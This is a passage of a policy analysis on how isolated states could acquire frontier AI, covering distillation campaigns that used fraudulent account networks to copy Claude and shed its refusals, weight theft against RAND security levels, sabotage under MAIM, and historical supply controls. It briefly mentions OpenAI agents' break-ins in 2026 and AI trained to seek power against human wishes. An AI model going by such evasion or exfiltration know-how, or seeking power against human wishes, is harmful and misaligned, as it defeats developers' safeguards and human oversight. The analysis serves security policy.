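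The models most worth downloading are Chinese. In the summer of 2026, Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, expected a "Chinese Mythos" by early 2027 at the latest (quoted in Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*).

This makes training a poor use of an isolated state's chips. If Iran managed to collect 16,000 H100s by mid-2027, it could train a model about as good as Grok 4, which was released two years earlier. But open models trail the frontier by only a few months, so Iran could already have downloaded a better one for free. Training would become worthwhile if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, or if a government feared that someone had planted hidden faults in them.

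### How distillation copies a model

Distillation trains a weaker model, called the student, on the answers of a stronger one. Engineers choose a skill, such as writing software, and send the stronger model thousands or millions of requests that exercise it. They then adjust the student's weights so that it becomes more likely to produce the same words. A laboratory that owns both models can also train the student on the probability the stronger model assigned to every word it might have used. A customer of a commercial service usually sees only the words the model produced, and so needs more examples.

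The stronger model can also grade the student's answers against a list of criteria, and the student's developers then reinforce the answers that score well. This lets the student learn from its own attempts as well as from another model's. It takes more compute than imitation because the student has to generate many answers.

Distillation works best for skills that show in the text of an answer. A good solution to a programming problem contains most of what the weaker model needs to learn, especially if the stronger model writes out its reasoning. The weaker model won't learn much about subjects the prompts didn't cover, and it may imitate the form of expert reasoning without being able to apply it to unfamiliar problems. It also won't reliably learn the stronger model's refusals. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) identifies the loss of these safeguards as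 the main security concern.

### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for just over 150,000. All three targeted Claude's reasoning or its ability to write code and use software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind completed answers.

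The companies reached Claude through resellers that spread their requests over large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another took its place. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

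OpenAI made a similar accusation the same month in a memo to a congressional committee, saying that people linked to DeepSeek had disguised the origin of their requests by sending them through third parties.

In a letter of 10 June, Anthropic told two senators that accounts run by Alibaba's Qwen team had held over 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks (Kundu, *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*). By September, Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges since May to Alibaba, according to 93.5 The Lloyd, an American radio station.

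The accused companies have said little. TechInformed reported that none of the first three had responded publicly at the time of its article, and Alibaba had not answered questions from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation is common across the industry. Anthropic agrees, and distils its own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. The dispute is about fake accounts and breaches of contract, which Tian's point doesn't address.

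Anthropic's evidence for who was responsible seems fairly good. It traced some requests to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says other companies saw the same people on their services. But it has not published the underlying records, so readers again have to take its word for the attribution.

There is much less evidence of how far the copying improved the Chinese models. Anthropic says their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they took from American ones. It gave no measurement, and it used the claim to defend export controls on chips, which it has long supported. The volumes suggest that the benefit varied by company. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, 151 million exchanges come to about 300 billion tokens, or 2% of the roughly 15 trillion that developers use to train a large open model. That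 is a lot if the exchanges are excellent examples of the skills a developer most wants. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make up only 0.002%, too little to explain much of its success.

Anthropic also argues that export controls limit distillation on this scale because it takes advanced chips. The argument is weak for imitation. Training a student the size of DeepSeek V3 on 300 billion tokens would take a hundred H100s about three weeks, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token and counting only the 37 billion parameters V3 uses for each token. The argument is stronger when the student generates its own attempts, and strongest for building a good student in the first place.

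Iran or North Korea could therefore distil a closed model if it found a few hundred chips and downloaded an open model to train on the closed model's answers. Those answers would cost a few million dollars at commercial prices. But Chinese companies have already done this work with better engineers, and anyone can download the models they publish for free, including whatever abilities they managed to copy. A state would have more reason to run its own small distillation campaign if it wanted one narrow skill that the published models lacked.

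### What a thief gets

Theft is the only route that would give a state a complete copy of a closed frontier model. RAND points out that a thief would then need only the compute to run the model and a description of its architecture (how its parts fit together), which the thief might be able to infer from the weights.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked and the developer permanently lost control of them. It cites a Meta model that appeared online in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither leak seems to have involved an intelligence service. In both cases, people outside the company already had a legitimate copy, and somebody passed it on.

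A thief would get the model as it was on the day of the theft, without the developer's later improvements, and open models might well catch up with it within a year. The thief wouldn't necessarily get the software that lets the model use tools and work through long tasks, though public versions of such software exist.

A spy could steal know-how instead. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same kind of analysis to the discoveries that make training cheaper or better. These discoveries are harder to protect than a file because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. China would gain a great deal from them because it has the chips and engineers to use them, while North Korea, which has neither, would gain almost nothing.

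### RAND's five security levels

RAND's framework for protecting model weights has become the standard. RAND researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways an attacker could get closer to obtaining a model's weights, from tricking an employee to a military takeover of the site, and defined five levels of security by the kind of attacker each should stop.

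| Level | Should withstand | Examples of the attackers | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attacks | Skilled individuals, capable groups making a moderate effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees | Two |
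| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Intelligence services and the hacking groups that states sponsor | Four |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The few operations a leading cyber power cares most about | Eight |

The lower levels are mostly ordinary security done thoroughly. From level 3 upwards, a developer has to assume that the attacker is already inside. It lets fewer people reach the weights and makes them work through software that won't let them copy the file. At level 4, the developer builds the most important protections into hardware instead of trusting software. These include a physical limit on how fast data can leave. At a megabyte a second, a one-terabyte model would take over eleven days to copy out, which gives somebody a chance to notice. Level 5 requires the developer to keep the weights on a completely isolated network, except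 when the model is serving customers.

RAND says a system at any of the first four levels can "likely thwart" the attackers in question, but only that one at level 5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. It said in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts agreed on the basics but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the measures for level 3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top state's most important operations.

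When it announced the report, RAND (2024) said that the most capable states would have a better than 80% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model, while an amateur might have less than a 20% chance. These are rough expert judgements about a single step of an attack on an ordinary technology company with only level 1 security, not the odds of stealing the weights of a well-defended laboratory.

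### How secure the leading laboratories are

The Financial Times has reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. According to Daily Sabah, the newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, as saying that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

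The assessments are not public, but an admission by Anthropic gives good reason to believe their general finding. In an August 2026 risk report, the company conceded that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or states using advanced methods, and it doubted that any leading developer had done better. A company gains little from admitting its own weakness, though the remark about competitors is more self-serving.

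By RAND's definitions, a developer at level 3 can probably stop a criminal gang but shouldn't expect to stop a determined leading intelligence service. Such a service could still fail, since it would have to get past several defences and move a very large file without anyone noticing. No government or company has publicly reported that a state stole a frontier model's weights. This offers limited reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that most of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

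Security will probably improve slowly. Rosen said that stronger protection would mean isolating systems, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to the weights, all of which could slow the development of new models. A company that does this alone risks falling behind its competitors. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies should "frankly be required to do a lot more". The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which details what a data centre would need to reach level 5, appeared in 2026, two years after RAND described that level.

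The three countries differ widely in their ability to steal a model. Russia's foreign intelligence service read senior Microsoft executives' email and got into some of the company's source code in 2023 and 2024, so it belongs among the attackers that level 3 isn't designed to stop. North Korea is poor but spends heavily on hacking. RAND cites an allegation, traced to a defector's account in 2015, that it put 10–20% of its military budget, or $400–800 million, into cyber operations. It also has many fraudulent remote workers who are practiced at getting hired by American technology companies, and RAND lists planting a job candidate among the ways to reach a model's weights. Permission to handle the weights is much harder to get than a job, though, and a company that interviews its engineers in person is harder to infiltrate this way. Iran's hackers have damaged foreign companies but have shown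 less ability to stay hidden inside well-defended ones.

### Which routes suit which states

The table ranks the five routes for each group of states by how likely an attempt is to succeed, with 1 the most likely. The rankings are judgements based on the evidence above and do not account for how much a state would gain.

| Route | What the state would have | North Korea, Iran, Cuba | Russia | China |
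|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading an open-weight model | A permanent copy, some months behind the frontier | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Covert use of a closed model | Temporary, monitored access to a stronger model | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Distilling a closed model | A better version of a weaker model | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Stealing a closed model's weights | A full copy of a frontier model | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Training a model near the frontier | A model of its own | 5 | 5 | 1 |

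The first two routes are easy for the isolated states, and the last is out of reach for now. Anthropic's trouble with resellers shows how hard it is to stop covert access. North Korea might succeed in stealing a model, and Iran is less likely to. Cuba has no known hacking force as capable as theirs, so it would probably have to rely on models it could download or rent.

Russia's ranking is the same, but theft is a much more serious possibility. Its intelligence services have the skill, and its companies have enough chips to run many copies of a stolen model. Russia also has a strong reason to try, because no easier route would give it a model as good as the best American ones without the risk of being cut off.

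China ranks first for training a frontier model because its companies already do so. Some of them have also distilled American models on a very large scale. China would also be the state most capable of stealing a model. A theft could help its developers make up the few months they are behind, and if they then published a model built on the stolen work, every other state in the table could download it.

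The table has little relevance to nonaligned states, because many of them can buy access and chips openly. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has trained its own models on American hardware. Such countries affect the estimate for the isolated states mainly because a front company could rent a few hundred chips there.

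## Strategic arguments for acting together

A hostile state that wants chips, model weights or a covert account can get them if just one country or company fails to stop it. A government that refuses to sell achieves little if another country sells instead. This is the main theoretical reason for a collective response. But only some kinds of protection need nearly everybody to take part, and one capable country can provide other kinds for the whole world. The economics of public goods helps to distinguish the two.

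### Weakest links, best shots and sums

A public good benefits everyone in a group, including members who did nothing to provide it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of such a good was the sum of the members' contributions. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two other possibilities. The amount can depend on the smallest contribution, as with a dyke that protects a town only as well as its lowest stretch, or on the largest, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and the town needs only the best vaccine.

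Suppose four countries can each contribute an effort, q, of between 0 and 10. Three contribute 10 and the fourth contributes nothing.

| Rule | Amount of the good | Result for 10, 10, 10 and 0 | Closest example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | min(q) | 0 | Denying chips or weights to a state |
| Sum | q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ | 30 | Pooling warnings about attacks |
| Best shot | max(q) | 10 | Testing what a model can do |

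When a buyer needs only a few chips, denial follows the weakest-link rule, because it works only if every supplier refuses. If three suppliers turn North Korea away and a fourth sells it sixteen H100s, North Korea can run a trillion-parameter model just as well as if all four had sold. But a training run the size of Grok 4's takes about 145,000 chips, so a supplier that lets 2,000 through doesn't undo the others' refusals.

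For cases in between, Hirshleifer suggested ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and giving the smallest the most weight. With weights of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, the contributions in the table give 8.75 out of a possible 18.75, so three strict suppliers still provide nearly half of the full protection. Chip controls can therefore withstand some leakage if the aim is to stop a state from training a frontier model, but hardly any if the aim is to stop it from running one. Withholding weights is the purest weakest-link case, because once one developer publishes a model, the other developers' restraint does nothing to stop a state that would be content with it.

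Testing is close to a best-shot good because one competent test of GLM-5.3 is useful to every government that reads the results. A second team can still catch the first one's mistakes, but a tenth adds very little. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, classes defence against large asteroids the same way, and expects somebody to provide it because at least one country has the means and enough self-interest to do so.

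Companies and agencies learn more by combining their warnings, because each sees a different part of the problem and a hacking group that one company bans may move to another. But additional warnings strengthen the evidence only if they are independent, and the Curveball case showed that they may not be.

The rules also affect how tempting it is to leave the work to others. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people play games under all three rules. As theory predicted, players shirked least under the weakest-link rule, where shirking spoils the result for the shirker too, and most under the best-shot rule, where each player can hope that someone else will do the work.

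This is encouraging for chip controls only if every supplier wants them to work. Suppose each of four suppliers values a successful denial at 10 and could make 4 by selling. A supplier that expects the other three to refuse will refuse too, since 10 is better than 4. If it expects any of them to sell, it will sell as well, because refusing would earn it nothing. Now suppose the fourth supplier values denial at only 2. It will sell whatever the others do, so they will sell too. The other three could prevent this by each paying the fourth 1 to refuse. The fourth would then get 5 for refusing, and the others would each be left with 9.

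So it matters who the reluctant supplier is and what it wants. AI Impacts puts nuclear nonproliferation in a separate class, "mutual restraint", in which countries provide the good by not doing something they have strong reasons to do. A chip exporter with one eager customer is in a similar position. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows mathematically that suitable institutions can increase cooperation on goods that depend mainly on the smaller contributions, and that some of these arrangements are self-enforcing. But its model starts with identical countries, whereas the difficulty here comes from differences between countries.

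Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) examine whether the public-good framework suits AI safety, drawing on climate change, nuclear safety and global health. The framework fits the problem of rogue states imperfectly, because governments can keep test results and warnings to themselves or share them only with friendly countries, and denying chips to Iran benefits only the countries that fear Iran.

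### Who would have to join

If different tasks follow different rules, they need different members. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement, in which a small coalition would do the most dangerous work, such as training models to do harm in order to learn what an enemy could do and how to counter it. The coalition would be built from the existing partnership between the British and American AI safety institutes. The paper advises against automatically extending it to the Five Eyes, because that alliance grew out of signals intelligence in the Second World War, not work on AI.

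A larger group would control the supply of computing hardware. Outside China, they note, six countries dominate the supply chain: the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel. Only the United States is also in the Five Eyes, the alliance whose agencies issued the June 2026 warning. The alliance is well placed to share intelligence, but its other four members therefore have little say over who gets the chips. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, belongs to few international bodies because China objects.

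Even the six couldn't do it alone, since the weakest controls may be in a country that makes no chips. Chips can pass through a trading hub, or an engineer can rent them in Malaysia. Nvidia, TSMC, Intel and AMD would also have to agree to build controls into the hardware, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which identifies adoption, more than technical difficulty, as the main obstacle. The paper expects these firms to prefer one international standard to several national ones. For poorer countries, it suggests subsidising controlled chips for health systems, farming advice and schools, which would be a practical form of the side payment in the example above.

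China is the hardest case. Zelikow and colleagues would welcome it into the wider suppliers' group if it set up its own safety institute, much as countries outside a military alliance can belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Writing in December 2024, they thought the world's best open-weight model might already be Chinese. The models that Z.ai and Moonshot have published since then strengthen the case for including China, because six suppliers that can keep chips from North Korea still cannot stop it from getting a Chinese model.

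Zelikow and colleagues are sceptical of universal arrangements. They think arms control worked where the two sides already understood each other's strategic needs, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear agreement. Other writers want both universal and allied bodies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, combines treaty institutions modelled on the nuclear ones with an American-led partnership of allies.

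### When a threat is enough

Governments that can't stop a hostile state from obtaining a model may still be able to discourage it from using the model in an attack. In the simplest version of deterrence theory, a state refrains if

p × C > B

where B is what it expects to gain, C is the cost that others would impose in response, and p is the chance that they would detect the attack and respond. If B is 100 and C is 300, p has to exceed one third.

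Before the allies can respond, they must notice an attack, establish who did it and agree what to do. If the chances of these are 80%, 60% and 70%, p is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.34, which is just enough for the threat to work. If the chance of identifying the attacker falls to 50%, p drops to 0.28 and the threat fails. Anthropic warns that the skill shown in an attack no longer reveals who is behind it, which suggests that AI may lower the chance of identifying attackers.

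Cooperation can raise both p and C. Allies that pool their records are more likely to identify an attacker, and sanctions by thirty countries hurt more than sanctions by one. But C includes only the costs that a state would not bear anyway, and North Korea has been under heavy sanctions for years. If these leave only 100 more to impose and B is still 100, deterrence would require p to be greater than 1, which is impossible. Neither perfect intelligence nor a larger alliance with the same few sanctions left to add would change that.

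Short of force, the allies have two options left. They could reduce B by making attacks less rewarding. If banks and cryptocurrency exchanges secured their systems well enough to cut the expected gain to 30, a cost of 100 would deter whenever p exceeded 0.3. Or they could give the state something to lose by lifting sanctions worth 200, on the understanding that an attack would bring them back. That would raise C from 100 to 300 and return the threshold to one third. The regime would have the money in the meantime, a serious drawback because it spends so much on hacking. Still, the arithmetic supports O'Sullivan's old proposal to attach the rogue label to behaviour instead of regimes, because a government that can never shed the label has little to gain from behaving better.

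None of this works against a state that downloads a model, since nobody can reliably see who has copied a public file. Deterrence also depends on what the state's leaders believe the figures to be, so a ruler who thinks the allies will never agree on a response will not be deterred, even if they would agree.

### The threat of sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy*

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the best-known strategy for powerful AI, relies on threats between great powers but not against rogue states. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Schmidt also co-wrote *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*.

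Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state that alone controlled such a system might be able to dominate every other state, and one that built it and lost control might endanger them all. Since either outcome threatens its rivals' survival, they would sabotage the project rather than wait. Each power should expect this and therefore not try to dominate the others. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and say the leading AI powers are already in it.

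They set out a ladder of escalation that begins with spying on a developer's staff and messages. Next comes covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, for which they cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Above that are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then physical attacks on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They also think burying a data centre would not offer much protection, because it would take three to five times as long to build, cost several hundred billion dollars, and remain vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

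To keep the standoff stable, "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres away from cities and accept inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend denying destabilising AI to "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. They regard such actors as less predictable than superpowers and say MAIM requires that only rational actors have this technology. Sellers of advanced chips would need licences that name each recipient, and inspectors would check that the recipients still had the chips. The chips could estimate their location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down if they were in the wrong country. Developers would guard their models' weights against terrorists and disloyal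 employees, and states would agree not to publish the weights of any model as good as an expert virologist.

The case for denial holds even if pariah states are rational, because it rests on the allies having little left to threaten them with. North Korea's thefts look quite calculated. They bring in money that the regime badly needs, and the response so far has not been harsh enough to stop them. By the inequality above, a perfectly rational state in that position would keep stealing.

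A bigger problem is that much of the strategy rests on comparing AI chips to enriched uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues support the comparison with evidence that the compute used in training closely tracks a model's performance. This is a good reason to think that chip controls limit what a state can train. But the proposed ban on publishing dangerous weights is much more important than tracking hardware for stopping a state from downloading a model. The ban is also harder to achieve, since it would need China's agreement.

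Russia does not fit the scheme well. It is too large and capable to count as a small pariah state, yet it has no frontier project to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues also do not try to protect weights from the most capable intelligence services, because they argue that doing so would take years and drive away the Chinese researchers on whom American companies depend. If that leaves Russia able to steal a model, the strategy offers little guidance on what should happen next.

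### Objections to MAIM

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also want to avoid a race but doubt that sabotage can hold one back for long. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field.) Some progress comes from better algorithms and chips, which don't depend on any one data centre. As both improve, developers will need smaller sites to reach the same level, and a rival will find fewer large targets worth hitting. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this in their own paper, which says that the standoff should not last for decades and should give states time to agree on ways of checking one another.

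The danger of escalation is more serious. The leading projects might become so secure that hackers can't damage them, perhaps because AI finds and fixes their flaws. A worried government would then have to choose between doing nothing and firing missiles. It might misjudge what was going on inside a building and hit the wrong one. Inspections would reduce this risk, but a state that had hidden a project would be the least likely to admit inspectors.

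Deterrence also works only if the governments it targets believe beforehand that it is real. A government won't expect sabotage, or hold back to avoid it, unless it thinks its rivals regard superintelligence as a mortal threat. Clear warnings about the escalation ladder would help, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. But governments would be harder to convince than they were about nuclear weapons, because everyone had seen what those weapons do, while experts still disagree about whether superintelligence is near.

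Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that countries locked in such a standoff might train their AI to outwit and overpower adversaries, which would make it more likely to seek power against human wishes. They do not settle whether the extra time for safety research would outweigh this risk. They also reach no overall verdict, because an open race could lead to nuclear war as well.

This dispute is less relevant to isolated states. Iran has no large AI cluster for a rival to sabotage, so MAIM does not threaten it. MAIM could still affect which models Iran can download, by slowing the American and Chinese projects that open models come from.

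### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a more ambitious bloc in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, developing quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use the lead to achieve military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries in return for their support, until its remaining opponents preferred accepting the same bargain to competing.

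The offer of benefits is the cleverest part of the plan because it gives reluctant countries a reason to join, which a weakest-link good needs, and gives hostile ones something to lose. The membership suits chip controls fairly well, since the six leading supplier countries outside China are all democracies, but it doesn't suit controls on open weights, where the most important country is China, which the coalition means to outrun. Anthropic would also profit from a policy that hampers its Chinese competitors, so support from people who don't sell AI would count for more.

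In an essay that year, Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, replied that nobody knows how to control AI that exceeds human abilities in every area, so a coalition that won the race would merely be the first to lose control. He proposed that the United States and China each impose binding safety standards at home, for their own protection, and then press other countries to adopt them. The standards would still allow narrower AI tools that people can control.

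Tegmark and Amodei disagree mainly about how hard AI is to control, and the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 make Tegmark's worry look less remote than it did in 2024. He objects to rushing to build ever stronger systems, not to keeping existing ones from North Korea. Someone who fully agreed with him could still support export licences, better security for model weights and shared warnings. Amodei's plan combines these defensive measures with a bid for supremacy, but they don't depend on it. Zelikow and colleagues, who also want a democratic advantage, leave open whether governments should push for AGI at all.

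### The case against a bloc

A bloc formed for defence may still look threatening to states outside it. International relations theorists call this the security dilemma. One state's precautions make another feel less safe, the second responds with its own, and both may end up worse off. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply a version of this to AI, arguing that a country that races convinces its rival that it must race too, so the belief that a race is inevitable can bring one about. They cite 2025 research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investments showed that it was racing to AGI.

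Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the incentives as a game between two countries. The numbers are one country's payoffs. The first column reflects the view of people who favour racing. The second lowers the value of a two-sided race because of dangers such as war or loss of control. The third also lowers the value of racing alone, because a small lead may not bring lasting dominance and rivals can erode that lead by theft or sabotage.

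| What happens | Case for racing | With the dangers of a race | With doubts about dominance too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the other country races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two columns, racing is better whatever the other country does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that this is no longer so in the third, which is true only because racing and restraint are worth the same if the other country holds back. If it races, racing is still better, by 1 to 0. On these payoffs, a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore race, unless its own choice affects what the rival does.

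The argument depends on how much one country's racing raises the chance that its rival will race. Suppose the rival has a 40% chance of racing if the country holds back and an 80% chance if it doesn't. Restraint then has an average payoff of 1.8, and racing 1.4. If racing raised the rival's chance only from 40% to 50%, racing would average 2.0 and restraint would be a mistake. The exact break-even point of 60% means little, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum care only about the order of the payoffs. Enforcement could make restraint the better choice by changing the payoffs. If sanctions reduced the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 2, a country that expected its rival to hold back would do better by holding back too.

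The security dilemma is a good argument about China but a weaker one about the isolated states. North Korea steals cryptocurrency because it needs money, and would do so whether or not its enemies had formed an AI coalition. Sabotage, however, may provoke even isolated states. After Stuxnet came to light in 2010, Iran invested heavily in its own hackers, and American prosecutors later charged Iranians with attacks on dozens of US banks that began in 2011. Iran had other reasons to build such a force, so this at most suggests that Stuxnet provoked it. Still, governments that treat Stuxnet as a model should take Iran's later actions into account.

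Opponents also suspect that the threat serves as an excuse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has argued against copyright restrictions by warning that they would hurt America's chances against China. Lobbyists could easily cite "rogue states" in the same way. But as long as open models follow the frontier so closely, each acceleration by the leading laboratories soon improves the models that Iran and North Korea can download. Fear of those two countries is therefore a reason for controls and better defences, and if anything for slowing frontier development.

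*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2026), which adopts the Chinese government's phrase about a "shared future for humankind", accuses some countries of using export controls and "technological blockades" to put their own security above the common good. It also says that no country can deal with global problems alone. British ministers have been saying almost exactly the same thing, so the disagreement is over whether cooperation may begin by excluding some countries.

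Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this difficulty, because their rogue actors are small states and terrorists, and they hope that China will guard its chips for the same reasons as the United States. Most current adversary lists in American law, however, group China with North Korea and Iran, even though the most useful way to keep strong models from those two countries is to persuade Chinese companies not to publish them. Nonaligned countries have similar grounds for complaint if a bloc treats their trade as suspect and offers nothing in return. These complaints matter because a weakest-link arrangement is unlikely to work if many of its members would be glad to see it fail.

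But wider membership also has drawbacks. Including China in the group that studies the most dangerous attacks would give it the results, and waiting for everyone's consent could take longer than open models take to catch up with closed ones. Zelikow and colleagues propose a small group for secrets and a large one for supplies. This seems the best answer to both problems, if the large group offers its members something worth having.

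### Which premises evidence could settle

Much of this disagreement is about facts. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior American national security figures for *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, and found that none were confident they could predict how AI would change relations between states. The paper lists the technical questions that matter most, several of which bear directly on the arguments above: how far AI lowers the resources needed for cyber, chemical or biological attacks, how much compute it takes to reach a dangerous level of ability, how quickly the cost falls, and whether AI could give one country a decisive advantage.

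The first three questions are the easiest to investigate, and tests and trials have begun to answer them. If the compute needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling, chip denial will become closer to a pure weakest-link good and harder to sustain. The question of decisive advantage is much harder because nobody can observe the answer until it is too late to be useful. MAIM and Amodei's coalition both depend on that answer, but the simple case for keeping strong models away from North Korea does not.

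Other premises are about how governments behave. Researchers could study whether chip controls have led China to publish more models or fewer, how often allies have agreed on a response to a cyberattack, and whether sanctioned states change course when offered relief. The answers would give rough values for p and C, which are now little more than guesses.

Scientists may one day be able to estimate the risk of losing control of AI, but somebody will still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Before the first atomic test, as Hendrycks and colleagues recount, Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what chance of igniting the atmosphere they could tolerate, and Compton put the limit at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind a rival.

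## What earlier and present supply controls have achieved

Earlier supply controls offer evidence on whether suppliers stay united and whether a determined buyer gets the technology anyway. Governments have tried to keep nuclear technology from particular states since the 1960s, missiles since the 1980s and hacking tools since 2013. Controls on AI chips date only from 2022, and the United States has changed them so often that it is hard to tell which policy produced which result.

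### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its suppliers' group

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the only regime in this table that binds its members under international law. In the others, governments agree on common lists or principles and apply them through their own laws.

| Regime | Since | What it restricts | Participants | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | Acquiring nuclear weapons, or helping others to | About 190 states | Member |
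| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Exports of nuclear material, equipment and related goods | 48 | Member |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Exports of missiles, large drones and their parts | 35 | Outside |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Exports of conventional arms and goods with military uses, including some software | 42 | Outside |
| Proliferation Security Initiative | 2003 | Shipments related to weapons of mass destruction | More than 100 | Outside |

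In 1963 President Kennedy said he could foresee a world in the 1970s with 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states. Today there are nine. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of them (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). Of the other four, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that only North Korea withdrew in the treaty's first fifty years, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. But a country can leave the treaty and its inspections behind. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, as Finke (2026) notes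 in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, but this hasn't made North Korea give up any warheads.

According to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*, the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and work towards disarmament in return for other states not acquiring nuclear weapons. Many members still resented the bargain, and Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed".

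India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response. But the group could restrain only its own members, and Pakistan was not one of them. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and later built a business on them. His network sold to Iran and Libya, had parts made in Malaysia and shipped them through Dubai. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2010), it also supplied North Korea with centrifuges, parts and designs before it was disrupted in 2003. Pakistan's government denies having authorised any of this. Khan said he either had permission or took no active part, and neither side has offered proof.

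*A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks* argues that supply controls don't account for how these networks adapt, so governments react to techniques already used instead of anticipating new ones. Malaysia and the Gulf both appear again in the case of AI chips.

### Missiles and interceptions at sea

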